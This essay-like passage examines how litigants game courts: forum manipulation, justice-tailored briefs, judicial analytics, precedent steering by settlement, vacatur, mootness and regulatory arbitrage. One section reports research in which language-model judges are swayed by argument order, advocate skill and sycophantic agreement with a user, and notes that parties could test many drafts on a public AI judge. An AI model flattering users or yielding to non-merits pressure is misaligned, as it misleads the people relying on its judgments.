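Anastasia Wullschleger bought prescription dog food, thinking it contained medicine. She claimed that it was ordinary dog food and that the prescription served only to make customers overpay. She sued in a Missouri state court under the state's consumer protection and antitrust laws and the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The defendants removed the case to federal court, which could also hear the state claims because they arose from the same facts. Wullschleger then deleted every mention of the federal act from her complaint and asked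 the judge to send the case back to state court.

The judge refused, but the Eighth Circuit reversed him and the Supreme Court unanimously affirmed. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that an amended complaint replaces the original, so a court's power to hear the case depends on the new one. Without a federal claim, the state claims were "supplemental to nothing", as FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Rules a Complaint With Leftover State-Law Claims Will Not Remain* quotes her. Appeals courts in five other circuits had held the opposite, according to Inside Class Actions' *Supreme Court Holds That Post-Removal Amendment of Complaint Can Destroy Federal Jurisdiction* (2025). They had relied mainly on a footnote, in a 2007 Supreme Court decision, that warned of forum manipulation. The defendants shared that worry. Royal Canin complained in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2023) that the Eighth Circuit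 had given plaintiffs a "roadmap" for undermining removal.

Morrison & Foerster's *Royal Canin* reports that other plaintiffs soon used it. In *Faulk v. JELD-WEN* (2025), homeowners' lawyers could return to state court by deleting the class allegations on which federal jurisdiction depended, which the Ninth Circuit's earlier rulings would not have allowed. In *Black v. Mantei* (2025), the Fourth Circuit sent a case back after the plaintiff disclaimed any damages connected with nationally traded securities.

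These plaintiffs had to give up their federal claims, which limits the tactic. Clermont and Eisenberg estimated that removal lowers a plaintiff's chance of winning from 50 to 39 percent. With those odds, a plaintiff would gain by dropping her federal claim unless it added more than about 28 percent to what she could expect to recover in federal court. This is only an illustration, because the estimate comes from suits between citizens of different states, where *Royal Canin* helps plaintiffs less. Such a suit must be worth more than $75,000 to be in federal court. But a plaintiff can't leave by asking for less after removal, because the Court treats the suit's value, like the parties' citizenship, as fixed at the start.

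When the plaintiff makes this choice, she can also know which federal judge has the case, which she didn't know when she first sued. She can then stay if the judge suits her and leave otherwise. Like the option to withdraw and refile, this is useful even to a plaintiff with no general preference for state court.

Plaintiffs can also keep a case in state court by suing another defendant from their own state, since federal jurisdiction over state-law disputes usually requires the two sides to come from different states. Federal courts disregard that defendant if the plaintiff has no possibility of winning against them. Courts have traditionally judged this from the complaint as it stood when the case was removed to federal court, and Morrison & Foerster expect litigants to ask whether that practice still holds after *Royal Canin*.

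### Briefs written for one justice

All nine justices normally hear a Supreme Court case together, so lawyers there can't choose among them. But in a closely divided case, they may need only one more vote and can write for the justice most likely to supply it. For years that was Anthony Kennedy, who voted with the winning side more often than any colleague in nine of the twelve terms starting in October 2005. He didn't belong to any particular school of interpretation, but he often returned to the theme of personal liberty, so lawyers could build their arguments around it.

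*Masterpiece Cakeshop* concerned a baker who refused to make a wedding cake for a same-sex couple, and many observers expected Justice Kennedy to decide it. Empirical SCOTUS's *Kennedy's Cake* (2017) found that the briefs cited his majority opinions more than any other justice's, counting decisions since the term he joined the Court. The lawyers may well have been writing for him, but any competent brief also had to discuss the Court's main gay rights decisions, which Kennedy had written.

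Lawyers can also match the type of reasoning to the judge. A textualist judge gives most weight to the wording of a statute, while a purposive judge looks more at what the legislature wanted to achieve. SCOTUSblog counted citations in briefs by the Solicitor General's office, which represents the federal government in the Supreme Court. Antonin Scalia, the Court's best-known textualist, came first with 80 pages of citations, ahead of Kagan with 70. SCOTUSblog suggests that the office cited Scalia, who died in 2016, because he has credibility with the current majority, which leans towards his method.

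Intent is hard to infer from the wording of a brief. Feldman (2026), in *Were Briefs in the Supreme Court Tariff Case Written with Specific Justices in Mind?*, compared 44 briefs about President Trump's tariffs with a profile of each justice's typical language. A brief about the wording of a statute will tend to resemble a textualist justice's opinions whether or not its author was writing for that justice. Feldman does not claim that writing for a particular justice determines votes.

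### Evidence that tailoring wins votes

Hazelton and Hinkle's *What Social Science Can Teach Us Regarding Briefing* draws on their analysis of more than 26,000 Supreme Court briefs filed between 1984 and 2015. They found that a side is more likely to win if its briefs cite the median justice, the one at the Court's ideological centre, more than its opponent's do. They do not give a separate size for this effect, and the citations may not cause the wins. If the median justice has written opinions that favour one side, that side will cite her more and also have a better chance of getting her vote.

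They also estimated what a side could gain by improving everything it controls at once, including citations to the median justice, the number and length of briefs, and the lawyers' experience. Moving every item from a low value to a high one raised the estimated chance of winning by 40 percentage points when other circumstances were favourable and by 68 points when they were not. Both estimates are large but very uncertain. If the items made no difference, chance would still produce estimates this large about 21 percent of the time in the first case and 7 percent in the second, and researchers usually require less than 5 percent. Because the estimates combine all the items, they also can't show how much of the gain came from tailoring.

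Better evidence comes from lawyers who used to work for a justice. In *The Influence of Personalized Knowledge at the Supreme Court*, Black and Owens examined forty years of votes and found that a justice's former law clerk was 16 percent more likely to win that justice's vote than an otherwise identical lawyer who had never clerked at the Court, and 14 to 16 percent more likely than one who had clerked for a different justice. The second comparison is more informative because both lawyers had been good enough to get a Supreme Court clerkship. Owens thinks former clerks benefit from knowing "the ins and outs of the justice's thought processes" (quoted in University of Wisconsin-Madison, *Law Firms Pay Supreme Court Clerks $400,000 Bonuses. What Are They Buying?*).

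The justice may instead trust a former employee more. Clients may also hire a justice's former clerk mainly when they think they can win that justice's vote. One vote seldom decides a case, and Hazelton and Hinkle report that the side with more former clerks gains more individual votes but is no more likely to win.

Most of this research concerns the Supreme Court. Tailoring should matter more before a trial judge, who decides alone, but there is much less evidence from trial courts. In the trial-court studies that Hazelton and Hinkle describe, readable and well-cited briefs did better on summary judgment, but such briefs might do better before any judge, so these findings don't show that tailoring works.

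### Judge analytics and the French ban

Lawyers who never clerked for a judge can study databases of her past rulings, but how much they learn depends on how consistent her personal leanings are. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) used the cases that judges cited early in their careers to predict how they would later rule. The most confident predictions were right more than 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. But early citations were significant predictors across all of a judge's rulings for only 6 to 8 percent of judges, so a lawyer would learn little from most judges' citations and perhaps a good deal from a few.

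France restricted such research in 2019 after a dispute over SupraLegem, a website that analysed court decisions. Lower-court judges sent its maker, Benesty, a large number of emails, and their union published several critical articles, according to Verfassungsblog (2019). Article 33 of the Justice Reform Act now forbids reusing judges' identities to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, according to ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*.

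The Senate added the ban to the government's bill with the government's support, according to FICPI (2019), an association of patent and trademark attorneys. Supporters argued that profiles would put pressure on judges and threaten their independence, that superficial analyses might rest on weak correlations, and that litigants would accuse judges of bias more often. They also worried about judges' safety and about forum shopping. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33* (pommedeterresautee), SupraLegem's maker recalls that officials cited his testimony to argue that publishing judges' names added nothing to his kind of analysis but made misuse easier.

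Two of these worries are somewhat at odds, since a profile built on weak correlations is not much help in choosing a judge, though it could still mislead litigants or unfairly damage a judge's reputation. The ban may also preserve the advantage of repeat players, because a firm that appears before the same judge every month can learn her habits without a database, while a newcomer can't. And it makes gaming harder to detect, because on its face Article 33 forbids researchers from comparing how named judges rule on randomly assigned cases.

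### Language models as judges

A lawyer can now ask a language model to play the judge, test several drafts on it and keep the one that does best. This helps with a human judge only as far as the model resembles her. If the judge is a language model that anyone can use, a party could test hundreds of drafts on the judge before filing. It therefore matters how easily such models change their decisions.

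Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this with 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose cases in which at least one judge had dissented, so that either answer was defensible. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model versions then acted as judges, each reading the facts and one argument per side. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judge that considered only the merits would side with each advocate about half the time.

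All twenty judges favoured the stronger advocate in a pair. Its average win rate ranged from 58 to about 70 percent depending on the judge, and from 63 to more than 90 percent when the strongest advocate faced the weakest. A better advocate probably sways human judges too, but it is hard to say by how much because courts don't rehear the same appeal with different lawyers.

The order of the arguments also mattered, although it has no legal significance. When the researchers reversed the order of the parties for the pair of advocates with the largest gap in ability, the decision changed in 11 percent of trials for the steadiest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 58 percent for the least steady, a small version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

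Some of these changes are ordinary randomness. When Gemini received no arguments, it departed from its usual answer in 8 to 11 percent of runs. At that rate, two identical runs could disagree up to 15 or 20 percent of the time, so the order may not have affected its decisions. The order probably did affect Claude Sonnet 4.5, which departed from its usual answer in only 3 to 5 percent of runs. Identical runs should therefore disagree at most 10 percent of the time, but reversing the order changed 16 to 18 percent of its decisions.

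An institution that uses a model as an arbitrator could guard against this by running each case in both orders and sending it to a person if the results differ, but the side with the better advocate would still have an advantage.

It is less clear whether the judges responded to legal substance or to style. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had two of the advocates argue against copies of themselves, and gave one copy in each pair a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, so substance had some effect. But the differences were small, and only one was statistically significant on its own. The eight comparisons also used the same two advocates and four judges, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent tests would be.

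These figures probably overstate how easily the models' answers would change in routine cases, since the researchers chose hard ones. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found more stable answers in a simpler task, deciding whether someone had broken a rule. Across five experiments, at least some models responded to the rule's text and purpose much as people do. Irrelevant instructions and arbitrary numbers in the prompt did not remove those effects.

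### Persuasion, gaming and the opponent's reply

One test for gaming is whether the judge could say in her written opinion why the argument persuaded her. She could write that the statute's wording favours the plaintiff, but not that the plaintiff's brief came first or flattered her by quoting her often. This is a better test than asking whether the argument would work equally well before another judge, which is too strict. Competent judges disagree about how much weight to give a statute's wording, and a lawyer who discusses the wording before a textualist is answering a real concern.

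Hazelton and Hinkle cite a quirk that clearly fails this test. Male justices penalized male lawyers for emotional language in their briefs but rewarded women for it. A client who chose a woman to write an emotional brief for that reason would raise his chance of winning without giving the Court a better reason to rule for him.

Citing a judge's own opinions can be persuasion or gaming. Her earlier reasoning may be binding law, and reminding her of it helps her stay consistent. But the citation may also appeal to her vanity, and Hazelton and Hinkle warn that a justice who notices this may react with derision.

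Defenders of the adversarial system can reply that the opponent exposes much of this. If a lawyer quotes a judge's old opinion out of context, the other side has a strong incentive to find the missing passage, and it can also cite her other opinions. When both sides know the judge equally well, their tailoring should largely cancel out, and confronting what she wrote before may help her decide better.

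Suttle and Lillis provide some evidence for this. They gave each model a one-sided argument against its initial decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its answer in 11 percent of trials when it saw only the argument, and in 55 percent when the conversation also included its earlier decision, so that a user seemed to be disagreeing with it. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. They argue that hearing both sides largely removes the problem because there is no single user to agree with.

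But the stronger advocates won that often even though every trial included an opponent. The advocates wrote without seeing each other's arguments, so the experiment did not test direct replies, which might have had more effect. A reply also helps only if the judge can compare the two arguments. The small version of GPT-5 changed its answer in 82 percent of trials after a one-sided argument. It seemed much harder to sway when given both sides, probably because it could not tell which argument was stronger.

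Human opponents do not always reply well. Hazelton and Hinkle cite research finding that when the party that brings a Supreme Court case changes how it frames the issue, the other side is less likely to succeed if it does not adapt its own framing. Some appeals to a judge's quirks are also hard to answer. A lawyer can correct a misleading quotation, but can hardly tell a judge that she is giving way to flattery, and can't expose a bias that neither of them has noticed.

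An opponent's reply is even less effective when a party changes the legal label on a claim. Royal Canin fought Wullschleger's amendment up to the Supreme Court and lost because the law allowed her to make it.

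## Settling, dropping and selecting cases to steer precedent

Five circuits had followed the rule Royal Canin wanted, so the company's defeat also took that rule away from many other companies sued there. If Royal Canin had settled with Wullschleger, those circuits would have kept their rule, at least until someone else brought the question to the Supreme Court.

Judges learn little from disputes that settle, so a company with many similar cases can influence what judges learn by choosing which ones to settle. Similarly, a policy influences the data that developers use to retrain its reward model.

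### Playing for rules

Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) contrasts repeat players, such as insurance companies, with "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, such as a spouse in a divorce or someone hurt in a car crash. A one-shotter wants the best result in her own case and has little reason to care what rule comes out of it. A repeat player has little at stake in any single case, so it will accept a worse result in one case to get a better rule for later ones. Galanter expects precedent to favour repeat players because they choose which cases to settle based partly on the rules that could result.

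Stewart Macaulay's research on car manufacturers and their dealers provides an example. A federal law let dealers sue a manufacturer that had not treated them in good faith. Few of these suits could cost a manufacturer much, but the companies wanted rulings that would guide their field staff. They could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000. They fought when the facts were bad for the dealer and could settle when they were good. Most dealers preferred money to a precedent, so the courts heard a run of cases that suited the manufacturers.

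The federal government is even more selective. Galanter cites research by Robert Scigliano, published in 1971, which found that the Solicitor General took only a tenth of the government's appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 percent of the appeals it brought, only slightly more than the two-thirds that appellants won in general. Its larger advantage was in cases that the other side appealed. It won 56 percent of those, compared with the usual rate of about a third for parties defending a lower court's ruling. Selecting appeals can't explain that advantage. Scigliano credits the office's expertise, its agreement with the justices on doctrine and the trust it had earned, partly by dropping weak cases, which is often just good practice.

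### What a precedent is worth

Suppose 1,000 people will later bring claims of $100,000 each against a firm, and a ruling in the present case will raise or lower each claimant's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The later claims total $100 million, so a favourable precedent saves the firm an expected $10 million and an unfavourable one costs it the same amount. If the firm wins the present case with probability q, the precedent's expected value to it is q × $10 million − (1 − q) × $10 million, or (2q − 1) × $10 million.

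In this example, the present claim is also for $100,000 and there are no legal fees. If q is 0.3, the firm expects to pay $70,000 in this case and lose another $4 million through the precedent, so it would gain by settling for anything below $4.07 million. A claimant who cares only about her own case should accept anything above $70,000, so the two could easily agree on $200,000, twice the most she could win in court. If q is 0.8, the firm expects to gain $6 million from the precedent, so it would rather go to judgment than have the claimant drop her case without payment.

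The firm switches from settling to litigating when q reaches 0.5. Suppose its chances of winning were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent across many cases. It would win half of them if all went to judgment, but if it settled every case with a chance below 50 percent, it would win 75 percent of the rest. Even if the judges decided each of those cases correctly, the published decisions would heavily favor the firm. A judge who knew what the firm had settled could allow for this, but settlements are often confidential.

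However, a settlement does not stop the next claimant from raising the same question. It only delays a ruling, which helps the firm only if a more favourable case is likely to follow. Suppose the firm pays $200,000 each to five claimants with strong cases and then litigates against a sixth with a weak one. Spending that $1 million raises the precedent's expected value from minus $4 million to plus $6 million. But if all 1,000 claimants had equally strong cases, paying each of them $200,000 would cost $200 million, twice as much as losing every claim. Steering therefore works best when cases differ in their facts, judges or lawyers and the firm can recognise the differences early. The firm also has to keep its generous settlements quiet, or it will attract more claims.

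Real organisations are less disciplined than this firm. Galanter notes that insurance companies sometimes litigate large claims they ought to settle, because an employee who approves a huge payment could damage their own career. He also points out that only a small fraction of cases involve a disagreement between the parties about what the rule is or ought to be.

### Erasing a ruling after settlement

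A firm that could erase unfavorable precedents would have less need to predict which cases it would lose. If q were 0.3, the firm would have a 30 percent chance of gaining $10 million, and if it lost, it would only have to pay the winner to cooperate in erasing the precedent. Before subtracting that payment, the precedent's expected value would rise from minus $4 million to plus $3 million, which would make it worthwhile to fight a case the firm would otherwise settle.

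The Supreme Court made this harder in *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994). Bancorp had lent money to the owner of an Idaho shopping mall, who filed for bankruptcy. The Ninth Circuit ruled against Bancorp on whether a bankrupt company's owners can keep a stake in it by investing new money, even if creditors who have not been paid in full object. That question mattered to lenders generally. The two sides settled after the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, and Bancorp asked the Court to vacate the Ninth Circuit's ruling, which would have erased it as a precedent.

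The justices unanimously refused. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a losing party who settles has chosen to give up its appeal, so it can't complain that no higher court reviewed the ruling. Quoting an earlier opinion, he added that precedents are "not merely the property of private litigants". Public Justice, an advocacy group that filed a brief in the case, argues in *US Bancorp. Mortgage Company v. Bonner Mall Partnership* that routine vacatur had let wealthy repeat litigants control the law by "effectively buying and destroying judicial decisions". The federal government, a frequent litigant, had supported Bancorp.

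Bancorp argued that vacatur encourages settlement. The Court replied that vacatur might discourage earlier settlement, because some litigants would "roll the dice" in the lower courts if they could have a loss vacated later. The Court admitted that it could not tell which effect was larger.

The Court left an exception for unusual circumstances, and appeals courts have applied it differently. In *ATSI Communications v. The Shaar Fund, Ltd* (2008), the Second Circuit refused to vacate a ruling even though the parties' settlement depended on vacatur. The Eleventh Circuit was more lenient in a dispute between two insurers. It had twice sent them to mediation, and they reached a settlement that also depended on vacatur. The trial judge refused to vacate his orders, but the Eleventh Circuit overruled him and vacated them, according to the legal news service JD Supra.

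The *Bancorp* rule also does not cover settlements made before a ruling. A party can listen to the appeal judges' questions at oral argument, conclude that it will probably lose and settle before they decide.

### Ending the case by changing the conduct

A defendant can also end a case by giving the plaintiff what she asked for. New York City used to bar people licensed to keep a handgun at home from taking it to a shooting range or second home outside the city. Three gun owners and a gun owners' association sued in 2013, and the city won in two courts. In January 2019 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. The city then relaxed its rule, and the state passed a law that made the old rule illegal.

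In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. City of New York* (2020), the Court held that the challenge to the old rule was moot, meaning it no longer involved a live dispute. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, writing that the Court had allowed its docket to be "manipulated in a way that should not be countenanced". He noted that the city had long insisted that the rule protected public safety, but once the justices took the case, the city told them it had no view on the constitutional questions.

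The city lost something by using this tactic. Gun owners could now take their handguns out of the city, and the Supreme Court vacated the appeals court ruling that the city had won. For the people who sued, this was a real improvement in the city's conduct and so not gaming. The city gained by postponing a decision about how strictly courts everywhere should review gun laws.

The postponement was short. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed that the case was moot but urged his colleagues to take another gun case soon. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the same association won a much broader ruling against New York's restrictions on carrying handguns in public.

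### Choosing the plaintiff

Lawyers who want to change the law look for a case with helpful facts. Courts make general rules by deciding disputes between particular people, so a sympathetic plaintiff can win a rule that will also govern many less sympathetic people. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has examined lawyers' attachment to this way of making rules.

The lawyers behind *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the 2008 case in which the Supreme Court recognised an individual right to keep a handgun at home, recruited six carefully chosen residents of Washington to challenge the city's ban. The appeals court dismissed five of them for lack of standing. The case survived because the city had rejected the sixth plaintiff Dick Heller's application to register a handgun.

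They also could not stop anyone else from suing. A criminal defendant may raise the same constitutional argument with much worse facts and get a ruling first. The first team of lawyers in the Alabama case had hurried to file because they had a similar worry.

The test for choosing a judge also applies to selecting a plaintiff. The selection is gaming to the extent that the same legal argument would have failed for a more typical plaintiff. However, someone has to bring the case, and a court may understand a law's effects better when it sees a person the law clearly harms. But the judge may then write a rule for everyone with only that person in mind.

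### Whether bad rules get litigated away

Paul Rubin and George Priest argued in 1977 that the selection of cases could improve the law even if judges did not try to improve it. They wanted to explain why judge-made law might be efficient, meaning that its rules keep people's total costs low. Rubin reviewed the debate in *Judge Made Law* (1998).

In Rubin's model, parties with equal stakes usually settle to save legal costs. An inefficient rule makes the stakes unequal, because it costs one side more in future cases than the other side gains. Settling a case leaves the rule in place, so the side it hurts keeps litigating until a court overturns the rule. Priest added that inefficient rules raise the amount at stake in each dispute, which also makes litigation more likely.

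Suppose that parties take a bad rule to judgment in 20 percent of years and a good rule in 5 percent, and judges decide by coin toss. Each year a bad rule then has a 10 percent chance of being replaced by a good one, and a good rule has a 2.5 percent chance of being replaced by a bad one. In the long run, the good rule will be in force 80 percent of the time (10 ÷ 12.5).

The same arithmetic applies to a repeat player. If it challenges rules it dislikes four times as often as its opponents challenge rules it likes, its preferred rule will be in force 80 percent of the time, whether or not that rule is efficient. If it also settles its weaker cases and so wins 75 percent of those that reach judgment, the share rises to 92 percent.

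Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1982 that the law could come to favour whichever side found it easiest to organise and pay for litigation. In *Common Law and Statute Law* (1982), Rubin used this argument to suggest that interest groups can work through courts as well as legislatures. By 1998 Rubin acknowledged that the evolutionary models had failed to explain why judge-made law would be efficient. William Landes and Richard Posner had identified another weakness, that a failed challenge can strengthen a bad precedent and so make parties more hesitant to attack it.

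The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued in 1992 that even judges who want efficient rules can't find them, because they see a biased sample of cases, determined partly by the existing rules. If a safety rule requires excessively expensive precautions, for example, companies that obey it seldom appear in court, so judges rarely hear what it costs. They mostly see the companies that disobeyed and the people who got hurt, so the rule looks sensible. This bias would exist even if nobody tried to steer precedent, and selective settlement adds to it.

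Later models also give little reason to expect the law to improve steadily. Miceli (2008) finds that the long-run mix of rules depends on selective litigation, judges' biases and the strength of precedent, and need not be efficient. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) conclude that when judges overrule precedents they dislike, the law converges on efficient rules only under implausibly strict conditions. In Hylton's model (2005, *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution*), rulings can gradually come to favour the better-informed litigant without any judge intending it. These models show that steering precedent is possible, but they don't measure how much of it happens.

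### Evidence from construction and employment cases

In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) tested whether the economic loss rule improved over time. Under this rule, someone who suffers a purely financial loss generally can't sue for negligence and has to rely on a contract. For example, a homeowner whose builder installed leaky windows can't sue him for negligence to recover the cost of refitting them, but if rain gets in and ruins her furniture, she can sue him for the furniture. They collected 461 state appeals court decisions from 1970 to 2005 in construction disputes, and recorded whether each court applied the rule, made a widely accepted exception or made an unusual one.

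The law never settled. The courts converged somewhat during the first 25 years, but in the last decade they increasingly made exceptions that most other states rejected. One of the researchers who found this was Posner, who had originally proposed that judge-made law was efficient. In *Rethinking the Efficiency of the Common Law*, Sokol (2019) likewise sees no general movement towards efficient rules, except in antitrust law, where the Supreme Court has pursued a single goal with little interference from Congress.

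These results count against Rubin and Priest's original prediction, but they don't clearly show steering either. Niblett and colleagues found that the parties' relative economic power influenced the law. But the rule that protects builders grew stronger in some states and weaker in others, when it should have grown steadily stronger if builders had controlled the precedents. Builders also sue architects, manufacturers and one another, so they don't all want the same rule.

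Employment law offers more direct support for Galanter, because workers are usually one-shotters and employers are often repeat players. Catherine Albiston tested his argument on judicial opinions about the Family and Medical Leave Act, which lets workers take time off for illness or a new child. *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process* explains that workers who use the law successfully often disappear from the judicial record. As a result, judges who later look for guidance find fewer examples of workers with good claims.

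The former federal judge Nancy Gertner reports a similar pattern in discrimination cases. In *Losers' Rules* (2012), she recalls Galanter's argument that employers have every incentive to settle strong claims and litigate weak ones. Written opinions can add to the imbalance, because a judge who ends a worker's case on summary judgment usually explains why, while one who lets it go to trial may write very little. Even judges who ruled for each side equally often could therefore publish far more reasons for rejecting claims than for accepting them.

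It is harder to say how much of the imbalance comes from deliberate selection. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* reports that a large body of research finds that repeat players do better in court. But much of that research compares organisations with individuals, and organisations may also have better lawyers or stronger cases. Another explanation is Hübert's (2019) model in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, where an unbiased trial judge who strongly dislikes reversal ends up favouring the party with more resources, because only the loser can appeal. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how strong the settled cases were.

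### Opponents who also play for rules

Steering precedent through settlements costs least when the opponent will never sue again. Some of the opponents Galanter lists, such as a union facing an employer or a regulator facing a company, are harder to buy off because they also care about future cases.

Suppose one organisation represents the present claimant and all 1,000 later ones. A precedent that costs the firm $10 million is now worth $10 million to its opponent. With q at 0.3, the organisation expects to gain $4.07 million from a judgment, $70,000 in this case and $4 million through the precedent, so it won't settle for less, and the firm won't pay more. Against a one-shotter, both sides could gain from a settlement anywhere between $70,000 and $4.07 million. Now only $4.07 million is acceptable to both. They may still settle to save legal fees, but the firm can no longer avoid a bad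 precedent cheaply.

Lawyers who bring the same kind of claim for many clients can partly fill this role. Rubin cites his work with Martin Bailey, which found that plaintiffs' lawyers shaped modern injury law. Galanter writes that lawyers in car accident cases share information about settlements, so a settlement can influence later ones almost as a precedent would. But the client decides whether to accept an offer, so her lawyer can't refuse it for the sake of future claimants.

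Public-interest groups face the same difficulty when they represent individuals. A group that wants a ruling may not get one because its client accepts a settlement. An organisation can avoid this by suing in its own name, as the gun owners' association did in New York. The city could not have ended that case by paying the three individual plaintiffs to settle, which may help explain why it had to change its rule instead.

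A class action makes buying off claimants far more expensive. If all the later claimants sue together, they have $100 million at stake, and with q at 0.3 they can expect to win about $70 million. The firm can still settle before a court rules, but it has to offer enough for the whole group rather than $200,000 for the first claimant. Companies can often prevent class actions by requiring customers or employees to arbitrate their disputes one at a time. An arbitrator's decision sets no binding precedent for the courts, so the company no longer has to choose which of those cases reach a judge.

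## Regulatory arbitrage: choosing the rule-maker

An arbitration clause affects only the people who agree to it, but a company can often choose which government makes its rules, long before anyone has a complaint against it. In the *Texas Law Review* (2010), the legal scholar Victor Fleischer explains that regulatory arbitrage changes a deal's legal structure while leaving its economics much the same, and that it pays as long as the regulatory savings exceed the cost of the new structure. One of his examples is a company that incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, although shareholders could supervise it more easily if it incorporated in Delaware.

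### Moving the activity, the address or the label

A firm can move the activity itself, for instance by shifting a trading desk from New York to London. This is expensive because people and equipment have to move too. It is also a doubtful case of arbitrage, since the economics of the business may change with the location. Moving only the legal address is much cheaper, because the company files papers in another state or country while its staff, factories and customers stay where they are.

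Investors can also avoid a rule without leaving the jurisdiction, by changing the legal form of a transaction. The United States withholds 30 percent of the dividends that its companies pay to many foreign shareholders, so an investor who is due $10 million receives $7 million. Fleischer describes how investors avoided this with a total-return swap, a contract in which a bank paid them the equivalent of the dividends and of any rise in the share price. The payment was not legally a dividend, so nobody withheld the tax. If the bank charged $500,000, the investor received $2.5 million more than by holding the shares directly. Congress began taxing many such payments in 2010.

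When the investment firm Blackstone went public in 2007, it counted as passive under tax law, which spared it corporate tax on most of its income, and as active under securities law, which spared it the rules for mutual funds. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) gives the example of Uber, which arranged its business so that its drivers would not count as employees.

Regulatory arbitrage differs from forum shopping in its timing. A patent owner who files in Marshall chooses a judge for one dispute about past events, while a company that moves its charter to Nevada chooses the law for all its future disputes between managers and shareholders, and can plan its conduct around that law. There may also be no opponent. A defendant in Marshall can ask for a transfer, but Fleischer describes the government as a third party to every deal that takes no part in the negotiations.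 The buyer and seller can redesign the deal to reduce the government's share, and the government normally can't change the rules partway through.

Partnoy (2019) argues in *The Law of Two Prices* that a difference in regulatory cost remains however many firms exploit it. In ordinary arbitrage, by contrast, traders who buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive push the two prices together. Closing the regulatory gap requires someone to change a rule, and the change may loosen the stricter regime instead of tightening the lighter one.

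Pollman asks why firms don't exploit more of the many differences between the world's laws. Part of her answer is that laws come in bundles. A technology company that left California for a lighter rule might also lose access to investors and engineers, and one that avoids rules too brazenly can lose public tolerance. Arbitrage should therefore be more common where firms can more easily choose one law without the rest.

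### Company charters and the two races

American companies can very easily choose their company law separately from where they do business, because the state where a company incorporates sets the rules for relations between its managers and shareholders. Delaware is the legal home of 66.7 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, according to an annual report cited in *No DExit* on the state's promotional site, Choose Delaware. Some of Delaware's appeal is legitimate, because its Court of Chancery has experienced judges who decide company disputes without a jury.

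The legal scholar William Cary argued in 1974 that states competing for corporate charters run a race to the bottom. Managers choose where to incorporate and states want the fees, so states write laws that please managers at shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors pay less for shares if the law lets managers exploit shareholders. Managers who want to raise money cheaply would then choose states whose laws protect shareholders, and states would race to the top.

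Winter's argument works best when a company first sells shares to the public, because the founders bear the discount themselves. It is weaker for a later move, because the other shareholders have already paid for their shares and a founder with most of the votes can approve the move even if they object. He also loses money if the share price falls, but he may gain more from the freedom to deal with the company on his own terms.

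Fleischer also objects that the race to the top assumes companies compare states or countries by the quality of their company law. If a company picks Bermuda for its taxes, its choice is not evidence of how good Bermuda's company law is, and its shareholders may end up with worse protection.

### Delaware's 2025 amendments

In January 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a $56 billion pay package that Tesla had given Elon Musk. The judge held that Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of that deal, although he had only about 22 percent of the votes, and that the company had not properly informed the shareholders who approved it. She considered his actual influence, not just his share of the votes, as adaptive adjudicators are meant to do. Tesla moved its charter to Texas that June, a year and a half before the Delaware Supreme Court restored the pay package in December 2025.

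By then the legislature had already passed Senate Bill 21, enacted on March 25, 2025. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) says the bill is widely viewed as an effort to win back companies that were considering leaving. The bill protects directors and controlling shareholders from damages and court orders over deals in which they have a conflict of interest, if those deals get the right approvals. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors* advises companies to seek approval from an informed committee of disinterested directors, from disinterested minority shareholders, or from both. The bill also stopped courts from treating anyone with less than a third of the votes as a controlling shareholder, a definition that would have excluded Musk.

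On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments, including their application to past transactions (Perla, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*).

Delaware's rivals were changing their laws too. Texas had opened a statewide business court in September 2024, and Nevada expanded its protections for directors and officers, according to *Is “DExit” real?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). In May 2025 Texas also let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of the stock before suing managers on the company's behalf. Tesla promptly adopted the maximum. Richard Tornetta, who had brought the pay case in Delaware, owned nine shares, while a 3 percent stake was worth more than $17 billion when Tesla moved to Texas.

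Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts 33 public companies worth at least $250 million that moved their charters out of Delaware between January 2024 and July 1, 2026, and five that moved in. That is few compared with the 3,579 listed companies of that size headquartered in the United States. But 12 of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, after 21 had left in the previous two years, though the faster pace may partly reflect the many shareholder votes held in spring. The amendments did not stop the departures, but they may have prevented others.

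In six of the twelve companies, the largest shareholder had more than a third of the votes. Michael Dell had 78 percent at Dell Technologies, which moved to Texas in June. At Archer Aviation, a proposal to move to Texas failed with 31 percent of the vote. Cary's account fits founder-controlled companies better than the rest.

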